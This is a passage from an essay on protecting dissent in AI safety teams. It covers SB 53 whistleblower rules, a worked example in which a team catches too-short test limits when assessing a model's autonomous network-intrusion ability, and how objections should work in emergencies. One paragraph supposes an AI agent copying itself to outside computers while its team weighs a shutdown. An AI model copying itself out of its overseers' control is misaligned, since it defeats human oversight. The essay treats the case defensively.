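- The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident.
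- The company has broken SB 53 itself.

The employee can disclose the problem to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix it. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

SB 53 probably wouldn't cover most of the challenges that a healthy research team needs. A junior who thinks that an evaluation is too easy, or that the lab is working on the wrong problem, may be right, but she isn't reporting a specific danger or a violation of the law. SB 53 also doesn't cover engineers whose jobs have nothing to do with safety incidents, though other California law protects employees who report legal violations. It doesn't apply to small research groups that train no large models. Its list of recipients omits journalists and outside evaluators, although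 contact with evaluators was central to the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in 2026.

An organisation therefore needs its own rules to protect ordinary disagreement. *Resource on whistleblowing and other ways of escalating concerns* (Wise, 2023) lists disagreement about strategy among the problems staff should be able to raise, and treats whistleblowing separately.

A written policy may still fail when the complaint concerns the leader. *Takes from staff at orgs with leadership that went off the rails* (Wise, 2023) draws on about eight people's accounts of organisations that had changed leaders after serious trouble. One said their organisation had a whistleblowing policy, but that staff found it hard to use against the leader, who controlled the process. Others advised sending anonymous staff surveys straight to the board and naming someone outside the leader's control to receive complaints.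 These are a few people's memories of organisations that went wrong, so they don't show how common the problem is. But the precautions take little effort and are much easier to agree on before anyone has a complaint.

### A risk assessment in 72 hours

Suppose six people at an AI company have 72 hours to approve a risk assessment that concludes a new model can't break into a company's network by itself. Lena leads the team. Omar and Ines are senior researchers, Mara and Jin joined this year, and Tomas is a security engineer who reports to a different director.

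| Hour | Step | What the team does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Briefing | Lena explains the question and the default, which is no approval. She gives everyone a part to check against the raw data and keeps her own view to herself. | 20 |
| 24 | Private written views | Each person writes down the chance that the assessment misses a serious danger, and one reason. Tomas reveals all six answers at once. | 30 |
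| 26 | Juniors first | Mara and Jin speak first and Lena speaks last, with five minutes each. | 30 |
| 26½ | Discussion | The team looks for a test that could settle the biggest disagreement. | 40 |
| 27 | Pause | Tomas may halt the approval for up to 20 hours. Only the chief executive can lift the pause early, and must give reasons in writing. | 5 |
| 48 | Decision | Lena decides and explains why. | 15 |
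| 49 | Recorded dissent | Lena summarises any remaining objection, and the dissenter corrects and signs it. | 20 for Lena, 10 for the dissenter |

Mara is assigned the test logs and finds that every test stopped after 30 minutes, though a real attacker could leave the model running all day. She writes 35%, while Lena writes 5% and the others write between 5% and 15%. If Lena had given her number first, Mara might have assumed there was a good reason for the time limit.

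Ines explains that the limit dates from an older model, which always gave up within minutes, but nobody knows whether the new model does the same. Tomas calls a pause while the team reruns ten of the tests with a 12-hour limit, and the model fails all ten.

Lena approves a release to 50 customers and orders another 40 long tests over the next two weeks. Mara still disagrees, because a model that succeeds 20% of the time would fail ten tests in a row about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). She wants to run the 40 tests first, since such a model would almost never fail all of them. Lena answers that she can quickly withdraw the model from 50 customers. They record both arguments and agree to reopen the decision if the model succeeds even once.

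Each of the six team members spends 140 minutes on these steps, or 14 hours in total, and Mara's dissent takes another half hour. If rerunning the tests takes two people four hours each, the total is 22.5 hours. Working eight hours a day, the team has 144 hours over three days, so the process uses about 16% of their time, and they would have spent some of those 22.5 hours in meetings anyway. The process also finishes with nearly a day to spare.

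If the team had three hours instead of 72, it could still do most of this in half an hour: a five-minute briefing, five minutes of writing, a minute for each person to speak, ten minutes of discussion and four for the decision. The 12-hour tests wouldn't fit, so Lena would have to refuse approval, which is the default, or ask for a later deadline.

Like OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts, the pause holds the work until someone has an answer. Tomas needs to be independent of Lena, or he will face the same pressures as Mara. He should also have to name the test that would end the pause, so that he can't block a release just because he dislikes it.

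### Emergencies and hierarchy

Dissent could waste time in an emergency. In *Finding your voice*, an article for trainee doctors, Frame (2018) warns that a team with a shallow authority gradient may decide too slowly in a crisis. But one of the shipping papers that Havinga and colleagues reviewed argued nearly the opposite, that hierarchy suits a ship's normal work and emergencies need a flatter structure. Both could be right about different parts of an emergency, because a crew needs one person to give orders and that person needs to hear at once if an order is wrong.

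A team can reduce the conflict by handling objections according to what they would delay. If an AI agent is copying itself to outside computers and the leader orders a shutdown, someone who thinks this is an overreaction can usually object afterwards. If the leader decides to leave the agent running, anyone who objects should be able to interrupt immediately. The team should list exceptions in advance, such as a system that hospitals depend on, where a sudden shutdown could do harm.

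Hierarchy can also help people coordinate. *Hierarchical cultural values predict success and mortality in high-stakes teams* (Anicich, Swaab and Galinsky, 2015) analysed records of more than 30,000 Himalayan climbers from 56 countries. Expeditions from more hierarchical countries got more climbers to the summit, but more of their climbers also died. Neither pattern appeared among solo climbers, which suggests that both are related to how groups work together. The researchers think hierarchy improves coordination but discourages lower-ranking climbers from mentioning problems.

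The study compares countries, so other differences between their expeditions may explain part of the result. Teams that push harder for the summit, for instance, might have more successes and more deaths regardless of their hierarchy. If the explanation is right, though, a safety team should keep a leader who assigns work and settles arguments, and make it especially easy to object when the team is deciding whether to continue or stop. An AI company that judges its teams only by how many models they release overlooks safety failures.

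Removing titles wouldn't solve the problem, because informal rank survives without them. Jo Freeman's essay *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* made this point about feminist groups in the early 1970s. Groups that claimed to have no leaders had them anyway, and members found these leaders harder to hold to account because nobody had chosen them. In an AI lab, the person others defer to may be a famous researcher with no staff, or a friend of the main funder. Whole professions can have low status too. At the National Academies' workshop, Melissa Valentine of Stanford described data scientists who had less power than others on their team and so had to compromise on practices they thought important.

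"Juniors first" should therefore mean that the people with the least influence speak first, whatever their job titles. A team that doesn't know who has the least influence can look at its written estimates from past decisions. If the others regularly revise their estimates towards Omar's but hardly ever towards Lena's, Omar should speak last, even though Lena is in charge.
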